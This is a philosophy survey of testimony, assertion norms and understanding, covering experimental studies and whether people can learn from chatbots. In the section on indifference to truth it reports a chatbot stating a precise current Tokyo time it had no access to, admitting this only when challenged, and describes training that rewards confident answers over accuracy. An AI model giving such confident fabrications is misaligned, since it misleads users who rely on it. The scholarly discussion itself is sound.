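Zagzebski and Hills deny that a speaker can give someone understanding just by telling them something. Zagzebski thinks that another person's word can at most prepare listeners to understand, because they have to grasp the connections for themselves. Grimm's example of the late arrival who says "Traffic" suggests that grasping them is sometimes effortless. Kenneth Boyd explains the difference by the listener's background knowledge. A physicist can easily understand the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment from a short description, while someone without that background can't. Malfatti adds that a speaker can produce understanding in others if she does so intentionally and understands the theory she is using, as Stella does.

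The disagreement has limited bearing on Gaszczyk's rule, which requires only that the explainer put listeners in a position to understand. If Bill's pupils all secretly wore headphones and learned nothing, he would still have done what the rule requires. Zagzebski could accept this, since she thinks speakers can prepare listeners to understand. For the same reason, the child's "Faulty wiring" may be a good explanation by Gaszczyk's rule. A neighbour who already knows how damaged cables heat up can work out the rest, even though the child can't.

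Morality is a special case because many people think it wrong to adopt moral views simply on someone else's word. Simion, in *The Explanation Proffering Norm of Moral Assertion* (2018), places part of the responsibility on the speaker. She holds that moral assertion serves to produce understanding in the audience, so a speaker who says that eating meat is wrong must both know it and offer a suitable explanation. "My sister told me" would then be a poor defence of the claim, even if the sister knew that eating meat was wrong.

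### Who owes an explanation

Like the knowledge norm, these rules only forbid, so none of them obliges anyone to explain. In *Explanatory Obligations*, Khalifa and Millson (2020) propose that someone is obliged to explain why something is so if and only if her role makes her responsible for answering that question. They deny that the obligation comes from anyone's knowledge or from an inquirer's interests. The investigator is obliged to explain the fire to the homeowner because investigating fires is her job. A passing electrician who could explain it equally well has no such obligation, and a stranger's curiosity about the case doesn't oblige anyone to explain it.

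On this view, someone can have a duty to explain something without being able to explain it. If the official's job includes answering the neighbour's questions about the fire, she may be responsible for an explanation that she can't give. It would be sensible for her to fetch the investigator. That solution isn't available when the people who wrote something are responsible for explaining it and none of them understands it.

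The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have designed rules for this situation. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry that such authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. They also worry about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 papers, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

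STOC lets authors use AI to write their papers, but they must submit with each one a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should give evidence of "the authors' own understanding", including the main ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the difficulties. The presenter must be visible and can't be AI-generated, though AI may help to prepare the slides. If the video doesn't arrive by the deadline, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn.

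The organisers don't suggest that a proof is any less correct if its authors don't understand it. The paper must contain every claim and proof that reviewers need, and the video may not fill gaps or correct errors. Reviewers needn't watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because none of its authors can explain it.

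Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), expects the video rule to check that at least one author understands the paper. He thinks that generating a whole video with AI would cost too much for now, and that reviewers could easily spot an author reading an AI-written script. He also fears that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers. Another limitation is that nobody can interrupt a recording. The child in the fire case could learn to recite a short talk on overheated cables without understanding it, and the neighbour would discover this only by asking a question that the talk didn't cover.

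## The view that only the reliability of the answer matters

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, unlike STOC's reviewers, has little reason to care what its authors understand, provided that the proof is correct. The reliability view extends this to answers in general, holding that a listener who gets a true answer from a reliable source learns it, whatever the source believes, knows or understands.

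The view is attractive because people learn from instruments, which have no beliefs. A nurse learns from a thermometer that a patient's temperature is 39 degrees, and a shopkeeper learns from a calculator that 263 crates of 48 bottles hold 12,624 bottles. A sailor can learn the time of high water from a tide table even if everyone who worked on it has died.

Graham's *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) gives a general argument for this kind of view. What people learn from each other's words is knowledge like any other. Knowledge requires at least a true belief held on a safe basis, one on which a person would not easily be mistaken. Listeners therefore need a safe basis for believing an answer, and the answerer's state of mind matters only if it affects how safe that basis is.

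This claim is about what listeners need in order to learn, so it doesn't conflict with the knowledge norm. An answerer could break that norm and still teach somebody something. The view also doesn't make the lucky guesser a good source, because he could just as easily have said "lightning", even though the neighbour gets a true belief about the wiring if she believes him.

### Learning from speakers who don't know

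According to an older principle, which philosophers call the transmission view, speakers can pass on only knowledge they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of the view's appeal to a comparison with memory. People can know something by remembering it only if they knew it before, and testimony may likewise preserve knowledge without creating any.

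Lackey attacks this principle in *Learning from Words* (2008). In a review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) sums up her position as the claim that testimony is a source of knowledge because the person giving it is reliable as a speaker, not as a believer. Lackey's main example is Stella, a teacher who doesn't believe that humans evolved but whose pupils seem to learn it from her. A defender of the transmission view can reply that the scientists behind Stella's textbooks knew it, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through her.

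This reply doesn't work against Graham's version of the case. A creationist teacher has studied evolution so thoroughly that she is an expert on fossils. On a field trip she finds a fossil proving that ancient humans once lived in the area, which nobody knew before. She tells her pupils this without believing it. She wouldn't have said it unless it were true, so they learn it from her, and they are the first people to know it.

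Lackey also describes Persia, whose eye doctor wrongly tells her that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She irrationally ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia has good reason to distrust her eyes, so she arguably doesn't know that there was a badger. But Fred has heard nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, and he seems to know that there was one.

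Conversely, a hearer sometimes can't learn the answer from a speaker who knows it. In another of Graham's cases, a man visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. He knows this is true, but he would have said the same if the boy were ill, to avoid upsetting her. She therefore can't learn from him how the boy is.

Defenders of the transmission view reply that the listeners in Lackey's and Graham's cases do gain knowledge, but by using the speaker's words as evidence, as one might use a footprint, rather than by taking the speaker's word. For example, Susan knows that her patient Phillip is cheerful only when the sun is shining. When he comes in cheerfully remarking on the sunshine, she believes him because of his mood. Graham answers that the pupils on the field trip, unlike Susan, draw no conclusions from what they know about their teacher, and respond to her exactly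 as they would to a teacher who believed what she said. He seems right about the pupils. In any case, the defenders concede that listeners can get knowledge from an answerer who lacks it, and dispute only whether to call this testimony.

### What an informant adds

Edward Craig distinguished informants, who cooperate with an inquirer, from mere sources of information. A thermometer can only be a source of information, but a person can be either. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* illustrates the difference with a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. If you can tell from his nose that the afternoon was sunny, he is a source of information. He is still only a source if you overhear him telling someone else that he forgot his sun cream. If you ask him about the weather and he tells you that it was sunny, he is your informant.

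Craig thought that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. According to *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018), a good informant in Craig's sense is honest, convincing, available, understandable and likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes. The inquirer must also be able to recognise the informant as a good one. An accurate thermometer with a clear display has most of these features, so it isn't obvious what the inquirer gains from asking a person instead.

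One advantage of informants is convenience, as Andow notes in a handout on Craig. To learn a tree's age from its stump, you have to know how to read the rings, but a forester can just tell you. Informants can also adapt to what the inquirer is trying to do. A friend who knows you are about to hang out the washing may add that rain is coming.

Craig also speaks of a "special flavour" in situations where people treat each other "as subjects with a common purpose". Fricker explains this with Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but they couldn't say he had let them down. Fricker adds a neighbour who asks Kant the time. If Kant answers from a watch he knows is unreliable and doesn't warn her, he lets her down, and she may resent it. On Fricker's account, she trusted him, which means she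 relied on him to answer competently and for the right sorts of reason.

It doesn't follow that the neighbour who asks learns more. If Kant's habits are as regular as a good watch, the neighbours who observe him know the time as well as she does. Craig does tie knowledge to informants, and he concludes that someone who lacks a belief in the answer doesn't know it and is only a potential source of information. On this view, Jean, the examinee who thinks he is guessing, wouldn't know the answers. But Craig's conclusion is about who counts as knowing, and doesn't settle what others can learn from Jean's exam paper.

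### Search engines and chatbots

Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, argues that a search engine has to identify the user's question and then help answer it. If a friend asked you how to cook eggs, a list of cookery books would be an odd reply. The list does answer a different question, "Where can I find information about how to cook eggs?", and Munton thinks this is the question people in effect put to a search engine. Good results are those that most efficiently narrow down the possible answers to the question about eggs, a standard Munton takes from Groenendijk and Stokhof's account of questions as partitions. A vaguer search, such as "devilled eggs", calls for pages that cover several likely questions, including what devilled eggs are and where they come from.

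Search engines can also fail at the first task. In 2011 Safiya Noble searched for "black girls" while looking for things to do with her teenage nieces, and the top results were all highly sexualised. Munton argues that a search engine can be at fault even if most people who type those words want such results, because some results are objectively more relevant to the words than others. A search engine that repeatedly interprets a phrase in one way also makes some information easier for everyone to find and think of.

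Noble's case is a problem for the claim that *only* reliability matters, since a page can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. But Munton's extra requirements also concern what the engine produces, and none of them requires the engine to have a mind.

People may give search engines more credit than this. Narayanan argues that they treat an engine's top results as if the engine were asserting them, and calls what they accept this way "bent testimony". A chatbot's output is easier to treat as assertion, because a chatbot replies in its own sentences. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) proposes judging these sentences as knowledge claims, meaning statements that come across as justified and reliable, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the system. By this standard, "The capital of France is Paris" is a good output. "Your package arrives Tuesday" is a bad one if the chatbot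 has no access to tracking data, even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. Similarly, a chatbot could properly blame the wiring for the house fire if its output depended on the published report, but not if it was merely naming a common cause of fires.

### Whether machine output means anything

DeVilling's proposal assumes that a chatbot's sentences make claims. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers, who can see what it is, will naturally think she means the baseball bat, but Hattangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, since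 any series of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages.

They then argue that language models lack such intentions, even unconscious ones. A model works on numerical codes for fragments of text, and Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is weak evidence, because the network then combines that code with those of the surrounding words, so its internal activity for "bat" differs between a passage about caves and one about baseball. In their better argument, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts show the same statistical patterns. A model trained on those texts would have the same adjustable numbers and give the same outputs as one trained on English, so nothing inside it would reflect what the words meant.

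Mandelkern and Linzen think the meaning of a model's words comes from outside the model. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. The proof was Gödel's. Yet Lucy has said something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Language models also get their words from people who use them meaningfully. If this is right, the thought experiment raises no problem, because the two models would mean different things, having learned from different communities, even though they were identical inside.

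Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. As Saul Kripke observed, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

Whether people can learn from meaningless output matters more for the reliability view, and Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that they can. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may produce a sentence like "A bat is a mammal and can fly." The reader pretends, in effect, that a competent speaker wrote it, and takes "bat" to mean the animal because the reply would otherwise be obviously false. Readers often gain knowledge this way. Hattangadi and Schoubye say that this isn't learning from testimony, but leave open what it is.

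Graham describes a case in which a listener learns something the speaker never asserted. Alan, who lives in Malibu, sees colours inverted and, without realising it, also uses colour words with inverted meanings. The sky looks yellow to him, and he calls it "blue", by which he means yellow. When he tells Eddie on the phone that there are blue skies for miles, Eddie comes to know that the sky in Malibu is blue, although Alan has asserted that it is yellow. One might object that Alan did say the sky was blue, since that is what "blue" means in English. But if so, a community's usage can fix what someone's words mean despite the speaker's intentions, which supports Mandelkern and Linzen.

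### Indifference to truth

Another objection is that chatbots don't care whether their answers are true. Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk "bullshit". In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, though what he says may be true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They call text "soft bullshit" if its producer doesn't care whether it is true, and "hard bullshit" if the producer is also trying to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise. (Humphries notes in a recording that Frankfurt seems to mean sometimes one and sometimes the other.) The three argue that ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to give the impression of describing the world accurately,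 not to do so.

DeVilling blames the way developers train chatbots. Human raters tend to prefer confident, complete replies to admissions of ignorance, so the training rewards replies that please people, accurate or not. In one exchange from October 2024, a user asked a chatbot for the current time in Tokyo, and it gave a time precise to the minute. It did not admit that it had no access to the time until the user pointed this out.

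If soft bullshit is any text from a source without concern for truth, a calculator produces it too, yet the shopkeeper learns from the calculator how many bottles there are. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the calculator's results reflect the concern for truth of the engineers who designed it to be accurate. That distinction seems fair, but it makes the charge one about how developers build chatbots, which they can change. DeVilling's own remedy is to reward chatbots for matching their confidence to the evidence and for declining to answer when they have none. This could make their answers more reliable even if the chatbots never cared about anything.

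Indifference to truth is a good reason to distrust a person, because someone who doesn't care what is true will often say what is false. How often a machine that is indifferent to truth produces falsehoods depends on how its developers built it. The label "bullshit" applies to all of a chatbot's outputs, including the correct ones, so it can't help a user tell an invented reference from a real one.

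### Telling reliable answers from unreliable ones

A reliable answer may be of little use to a listener who can't recognise it as one. Graham uses a case of Lackey's in which Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. She knows that it is six blocks east and tells him so, but everyone else in that part of the city is a liar or incompetent. Graham thinks that Pierre doesn't learn where the tower is, because asking whoever was closest could easily have misled him. The same would be true of a nurse who happened to pick the only working thermometer from a drawer of broken ones.

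Graham concludes that a reliable assertion isn't enough, and that the listener's whole way of getting the answer must be safe. On the simplest form of the view, only the source matters. Graham's version makes the listener's skill in choosing and checking sources important too, but still doesn't require the answerer to have any particular mental state.

Chatbots can make such choices difficult by sounding equally sure of everything. DeVilling imagines a system that gives 50 answers with 70 per cent confidence and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. But if it words every reply as "The answer is X", users can't tell these answers from ones it is almost certain of. DeVilling suggests that the wording should vary with the confidence, so that users know which answers to check.

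Philosophers disagree about how much checking listeners must do. Some require independent reasons to think a speaker is reliable, but three-year-olds have no such reasons and still seem to learn from their parents. Others say listeners may believe what they hear unless they have grounds for doubt. Lackey objects with the example of someone who finds a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English. It appears to describe hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but would be irrational to believe it just because they read it there. Someone using an unfamiliar chatbot for the first time may be in a similar position if they know nothing about how it works or what experience others have had with it. Checking its replies on a subject gives them reasons to trust it on that subject, though perhaps not on others.

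### Comparing equally reliable sources

According to the assurance view, someone who tells you something guarantees that it is true, and the guarantee is part of what justifies you in believing it. If a chatbot's answer is wrong, there may be nobody to hold to account, and defenders of the view think that this affects what listeners gain even when the answer is right.

Lackey replies with a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend has given a guarantee only to you, yet Evelyn seems to know that the shop is open just as well as you do. If the shop turns out to be closed, you may have a complaint against your friend that Evelyn lacks, but that difference concerns what your friend owes each of you. Someone can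 also take responsibility for a source that has no beliefs, as a publisher can for a misprint in a tide table. A company could likewise take responsibility for its chatbot's mistakes without having an opinion about each reply.

The case suggests how to settle whether an answerer's knowledge matters to listeners in its own right. Suppose the neighbour could ask either the investigator or a chatbot about the fire, both were equally likely to be right, and she had equally good reasons to rely on each. The reliability view implies that she would learn the cause equally well from either. Its opponents need to identify something that would leave her worse placed to know the cause if she asked the chatbot.

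Zimmerman suggests that if Stella's pupils found out that she rejects evolution on faith, and why, some of them might come to share her outlook. He takes this as a sign that their belief in evolution had rested partly on assumptions about what she believed. But people who don't believe what they say are usually less reliable, so learning of her disbelief would give the pupils a reason to doubt her reliability, unless they also learned that she teaches only what the evidence supports. Zimmerman himself points out that liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like Stella, which explains why listeners generally care about a speaker's beliefs.

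It also matters whether the chatbot is as reliable as the investigator beyond the first answer. The investigator can explain how a damaged cable starts a fire, and she could tell the neighbour if new evidence pointed to lightning. A chatbot that matched her only on the first answer might do neither. The neighbour would then lose something by asking the chatbot instead, even though she would still learn the cause of the fire.

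## Which standard people apply when they judge answers

Philosophers often defend a norm by saying what most people would think about a case. Some find it obvious that Smith is allowed to give directions that are wrong only because of a closure he hasn't heard about. Others think he made a mistake but has a good excuse. Since 2013, researchers have put cases like this to people with no stake in the theories. Participants clearly expect answerers to have good evidence, but the results conflict on whether a well-founded answer breaks a rule if it turns out to be false.

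### Maria's inventory

In *The test of truth*, Turri recruited 66 Americans online to read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she needs an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory says that she does. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria *should* tell her guest that she has one. Only 3 per cent said no when she had the watch, but over 80 per cent said no when she didn't, although her evidence was the same.

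In a follow-up with 92 people, some first had to say whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she had the watch. Even then, 68 per cent said she shouldn't give the false answer. Three-quarters of all the participants said the truth had mattered more to them than her evidence. Raising the stakes made no significant difference. When a neighbour asked out of idle curiosity, 71 per cent said she shouldn't give it, compared with 65 per cent when an insurance appraiser asked and 74 per cent when a federal prosecutor did.

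### False answers that people accept

Kneer got very different results in *The norm of assertion* with a story much like that of Jones and his stopped clock. June is at a station when her friend Joe phones and asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5.30, but it stopped weeks ago and the time is really 4.18. Of the participants asked whether June *should* say that it is 5.30, 65 per cent said yes. Others were asked whether she was permitted to say it, or whether it was appropriate, and 85 per cent of them said yes. Hardly any of these participants thought it really was 5.30.

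In another of Kneer's stories, Bob's friend Jill drove a Buick for years, but Bob doesn't know that she has just replaced it with a Mercedes. Bob's wife asks him what kind of car Jill drives. Kneer found that 90 per cent of participants thought it appropriate for Bob to say that she drives an American car, and 65 per cent thought he should say so.

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, gave 495 people a version of this story in their own languages. When Jill had switched to a German car, so the answer was false, 80 per cent of the Americans, 75 per cent of the Germans and 83 per cent of the Japanese still said Bob should say her car was American. Participants were somewhat more willing to accept his answer when it was true, but Kneer concludes that people object to claims for being unjustified rather than for being false.

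### What "should" asks

In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) think most people misunderstood Turri's question. "Should" can concern rules, as in "You should stop at a red light", or a person's aims, as in "You should take the earlier train". Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, so saying that she has the watch would defeat her aim, whether or not it broke a rule.

*Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham, 2023) describes a repeat of Turri's experiment with a follow-up question. Of 202 participants, 180 said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch. Half of these 180 were then asked to choose between two reasons. Of that half, 64 per cent said that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, even if she broke no rule, and 35 per cent said that she would also break a rule.

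Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the story so that Maria has already given the false answer and it is too late to advise her. In this version, 82 per cent agreed that she should have told her guest she had the watch, and in a separate group 73 per cent rejected the statement that she should *not* have. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel had found a similar reversal in 2019, when they asked whether Maria was *permitted* to tell her guest. Turri objected that Reuter and Brössel had also changed whether she had already spoken. That makes it hard to say which change mattered in their study, but Marsili and Wiegmann got the reversal while keeping the word "should".

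The table shows how many people accepted a well-founded but false answer in these experiments.

| Story | Question | Accepted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's watch, original study | Should she tell her guest? | under 20% |
| Maria's watch, 2019 study | Should she tell her guest? | 19% |
| Maria's watch, 2019 study | Is she permitted to tell her guest? | 77% |
| Maria's watch, 2021 study | Should she tell her guest? | 11% |
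| Maria's watch, 2021 study | Should she have told her guest? | 82% |
| June's clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| June's clock | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
| Jill's car, United States, 2021 | Should Bob say it? | 80% |

The wording matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most people also said that June and Bob *should* give their false answers. Reuter and Brössel suspected that people judged Maria more harshly because she knows her inventory isn't perfect. But Marsili and Wiegmann left that detail out, and 89 per cent still said that she shouldn't give the false answer. Turri replies in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* that follow-up studies found a confound in Kneer's earlier experiments, and that people again seemed to require truth once researchers had removed it.

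Mikkel Gerken has argued that Turri's results reflect outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Another of Turri's findings fits this suggestion. He let people choose Maria's reply from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was that she *probably* had the watch, but when it was right, most people wanted her to say that she had it. Maria couldn't follow this advice, because she sees the same entry either way. The participants seem to have relied on information she lacked. This isn't decisive, though, because people can break a rule without being able to tell, as a driver with a faulty speedometer can break the speed limit.

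### Rule-breaking with an excuse

Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that people who accept Maria's false answer are excusing her. There is good evidence that people do this in other situations. In *Objections and Replies*, Turri describes Brenda, who enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar. A factory mix-up has put artificial sweetener in her packet labelled "natural sugar". Nearly everyone says that she deserves no criticism, but about half also say that she didn't break the rules, even though she did. When asked whether she *unintentionally* broke them, virtually everyone says yes. Turri thinks people deny that she broke the rules because admitting it would sound like blaming her.

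In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili reply that excuses like this sway only about half of participants, whereas at least three-quarters accept false answers in several studies. They also point out that defenders of the knowledge norm first cited people's disapproval of false answers as evidence for the norm, but now say they expected people to approve of such answers.

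Kneer tested the idea that people approve of a false answer only because they excuse the speaker. In the story, Julie tells her husband that there is yoghurt in the fridge, but she carelessly bought sour cream. If the idea is right, people's approval of her answer should depend on whether they think anyone could reproach her. Across several versions of the story, it depended instead on whether they thought her belief was justified.

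Marsili and Wiegmann asked people who had accepted Maria's answer whether she had inadvertently broken the rules of conversation, or had broken no rule because she had the best reasons to believe what she said. Of 155 people, 139 chose the second option. According to Graham's report of the wording, however, some participants could choose the first option only by saying that Maria should have given her answer "because she violated the rules of conversation". This makes little sense, so it isn't surprising that few people chose it.

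A later version of the experiment avoided this problem, and 76 per cent of participants said that Maria was permitted to give her answer. Of these, 74 per cent said she did the right thing by relying on the evidence available to her, and 26 per cent said she had a responsibility to tell the truth but was excusable. So about 56 per cent of all participants accepted the false answer without reservation, and about 20 per cent excused it. Most of the other 24 per cent, who said she shouldn't have given it, explained this by her aims and not by a rule. This is better evidence that most people don't require truth, but the majority is much smaller than the 82 per cent in the table suggests.

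### Separating knowledge from good evidence

To test whether people require knowledge or only truth, researchers need stories in which an answer is true and rests on good evidence but falls short of knowledge. In another version of June's story, the stopped clock happens to show the right time. Of the people asked whether June should say that it was 5.30, 95 per cent thought she should, but only 38 per cent thought she knew it. The result was similar when Jill had replaced her Buick with a Pontiac, another American car. Everyone asked whether Bob should say that she drove an American car said yes, but only 32 per cent said he knew it.

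Turri's experiments with Gettier cases support the knowledge norm instead. In one, Sarah's son asks whether a building is a barn, and she is looking at the only real barn among many fakes. Participants overwhelmingly said that she knew it was a barn and that she should tell him so. In another, Angelo hears loud bangs in a forest and concludes that someone is hunting deer nearby. The bangs came from a vehicle backfiring, but a bowhunter he hasn't seen or heard happens to be hunting deer nearby. In cases like Angelo's, people sometimes said that the speaker knew the answer and sometimes that he didn't, but they rarely said that he knew it and shouldn't give it, or that he didn't know it and should.

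Kneer suspects that Turri's response options discouraged participants from doing so. They had to choose one of four combinations, including that the speaker didn't know the answer but should give it. That may sound as if the speaker had no good reason for the answer. Kneer's separate yes-or-no questions avoid this problem. In any case, Sarah's story doesn't help decide between the norms, because most people think she knows.

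Turri reviews several more direct tests in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*. In one, somebody asks Mallory, who manages a farmers' market, whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly everyone thought she should say yes in the version of the story where she knew that they do, and hardly anyone thought so in the version where she didn't know. But someone who doesn't know that avocados contain vitamin K usually has no good evidence for it either, so any norm that requires good evidence predicts the same result.

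In another, Alicia looks at the water at a beach that officials have wrongly declared unsafe. Depending on the version, she thinks, is certain or knows that it is safe to swim. The water is safe in all three versions. People tended to agree that she should tell others so when she knew, but not when she only thought so or was certain. Turri takes this to show that knowledge matters beyond true belief and certainty. However, looking at water is a poor way to find out whether it is safe, and readers can infer from the word "knows" that Alicia must have had better grounds.

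A study by Turri and Wesley Buckwalter gives the knowledge norm more support. They asked people about Christina, who writes a coffee shop's menu and has strong but indirect evidence that the latest coffee contains no traces of pine nuts. People judged whether she should write this on the menu, as well as whether it was true and what evidence, belief and knowledge she had. Their judgments about her knowledge best predicted whether they thought she should write it.

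People seem to require at least good evidence for an answer. In one of Kneer's experiments, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. Among 149 Americans, 93 per cent approved of his answer when he had read the gate number on the departures board, but only 16 per cent did when he had a hunch, even though 85 per cent agreed that he believed it. When Kneer repeated the experiment in three countries, approval of the hunch was 12 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan. Sincere belief is therefore not enough, but these results do not show whether people require knowledge or only good evidence, because a hunch meets neither standard.

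Kneer and Marsili cite further evidence from Pozzi and Mazzarella's 2023 study of speakers' reputations. Speakers lost credibility when they confidently said something true on poor evidence, but not when they confidently said something false on good evidence. This suggests that people decide whom to trust by looking at the speaker's evidence, which makes sense if they want to know how reliable future answers will be.

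### Answers without belief

Lackey used the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution, to argue that people may properly assert things they don't believe. Turri found that people strongly agree that Stella should tell her pupils that humans evolved. But they agree just as strongly that she believes and knows it, even though in the story she believes evolutionary theory is false. If they are right, she is not a counterexample to the knowledge norm.

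Lackey can reply that these participants aren't judging the case as she described it. They may also be crediting Stella only with thin belief, which consists in stored information. A better test of Lackey's claim would use a speaker like Sebastian, the grieving paediatrician, and look only at participants who agree that he doesn't believe what he says.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found that people were more willing to say that a panicking examinee knew a date than that she believed it. This supports Radford's view that people can know things they don't believe. Rose and Schaffer replied that the word "believe" can suggest a conscious thought. When they made it clear that a belief can be stored in the mind without being consciously available, people tended to say that the examinee did believe it. So the results of these experiments also depend on how people interpret the word "believe".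 Neither team asked participants whether the examinee should give the answer, so the results bear on the norm only indirectly.

### What would decide between the norms

Even perfectly worded questions might not reveal the rule that Williamson has in mind. Graham distinguishes a constitutive rule, which makes assertion the act it is, from a social norm, which people enforce by criticising those who break it. The two can differ, as in professional basketball, where referees rarely enforce the rules against contact strictly. If most people accept well-founded false answers, that is good evidence about the social norm. Williamson could still say that assertion has a stricter constitutive rule, but he would need evidence for it other than what people permit.

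Graham thinks that the best answers express knowledge but that people permit answers backed by good evidence. Turri defended much the same position in 2014 but later gave it up, because he came to think that people who approve of false answers are merely excusing them. Graham still has to explain why "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds odd. He mentions Peter van Elswyk's proposal that plain statements contain an unspoken "I know", as if the speaker had said "Dogs bark, I know". The second half of the sentence would then conflict with the meaning of the first, whatever the rule for assertion is.

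The most useful experiment would include both June's stopped clock and Brenda's baking contest. June's answer is true whether or not the clock works, so outcome bias couldn't explain a difference between judgements of the working-clock and stopped-clock versions. Participants would say separately whether June knew the time, whether she unintentionally broke a rule of conversation, whether she deserved blame and whether her answer was a good one. Suppose most participants denied that June knew the time when the clock had stopped. If they said that she broke no rule, even unintentionally, but that Brenda did, this would strongly favour justified belief over knowledge. If they said that both women unintentionally broke a rule, the knowledge norm would gain support, provided that they didn't say the same of June when the clock was working.

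All of these stories are about human speakers, and people may expect something different from a machine. Researchers could test this with a version of the story in which a chatbot consults Maria's inventory and answers her guest. If people judged the chatbot's answer the same way they judge Maria's, while denying that it believes anything, they would seem to be judging the evidence behind an answer rather than the answerer's belief.

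## What understanding contributes to a coherent answer

The answers in these experiments are about a sentence long, such as "It's 5.30", so they don't need organising. A longer answer can be hard to use even when everything in it is true and well supported, if the speaker leaves the listener to work out how the facts fit together. Gaszczyk observes that someone who has gathered a hundred true propositions about evolution doesn't yet understand it, because understanding also requires grasping the connections between them. If a coherent answer depends on those connections, knowing each of the facts may not be enough to give one.

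### Eight facts about an outbreak

Suppose a stomach illness spreads through a town in May. By the end of the month a health officer has eight facts, which she learned in this order:

1. The first patients fell ill on 10 May.
2. Nearly all the patients live in the east of the town.
3. They were no likelier than healthy residents to have eaten at the town fair.
4. Tests on the patients found *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that cattle often carry.
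5. The east of the town gets its water from a reservoir below a cattle pasture, and the west has a separate supply.
6. The chlorine in the town's water doesn't kill this parasite.
7. The filter at the reservoir was out of order from 1 to 6 May.
8. Heavy rain on 2 May washed manure from the pasture into the reservoir.

A resident asks why so many people are ill. The officer could read out the list, and everything she said would be true and on the subject. Or she could say this:

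"Heavy rain washed manure into the reservoir that supplies the east of the town. The manure carried a parasite that chlorine doesn't kill. The filter that normally removes it was out of order. People drank the water and began to fall ill about a week later."

The second answer leaves out several of the facts and adds a few that weren't on the list, such as that the filter normally removes the parasite and that people caught it from the water. These additions show what depended on what.

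The officer had to see that the fair made no difference in order to leave it out. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe James Woodward's view that "seeing" or "grasping" connections means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The same people would have fallen ill if the town had cancelled the fair, but probably not if the filter had been working. The officer can use the same test to choose what to include.

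The test also helps the officer order the facts. She learned about the patients first and the rain last, but the illness depended on the rain. The facts don't form a single chain, because the rain, the pasture and the broken filter had to coincide, but she still has to present them one after another. Morales Carbonell, in *Compressing graphs*, quotes Ted Nelson's description of writing as "reducing a tapestry of interconnections to a narrow sequence". More than one sequence would work. If the resident had asked who was to blame, the officer might have begun with the filter.

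### Follow-up questions

The difference between the two answers is clearest when the resident asks another question. The table compares someone who has memorised the list with someone who also sees how the facts connect.

| Follow-up question | With only the list | With the connections |
|---|---|---|
| When did people start falling ill? | 10 May | 10 May |
| Which part of the town is affected? | the east | the east |
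| Would a working filter have prevented it? | can't say | very probably |
| Would heavier rain have made people in the west ill? | can't say | probably not, as their water comes from elsewhere |
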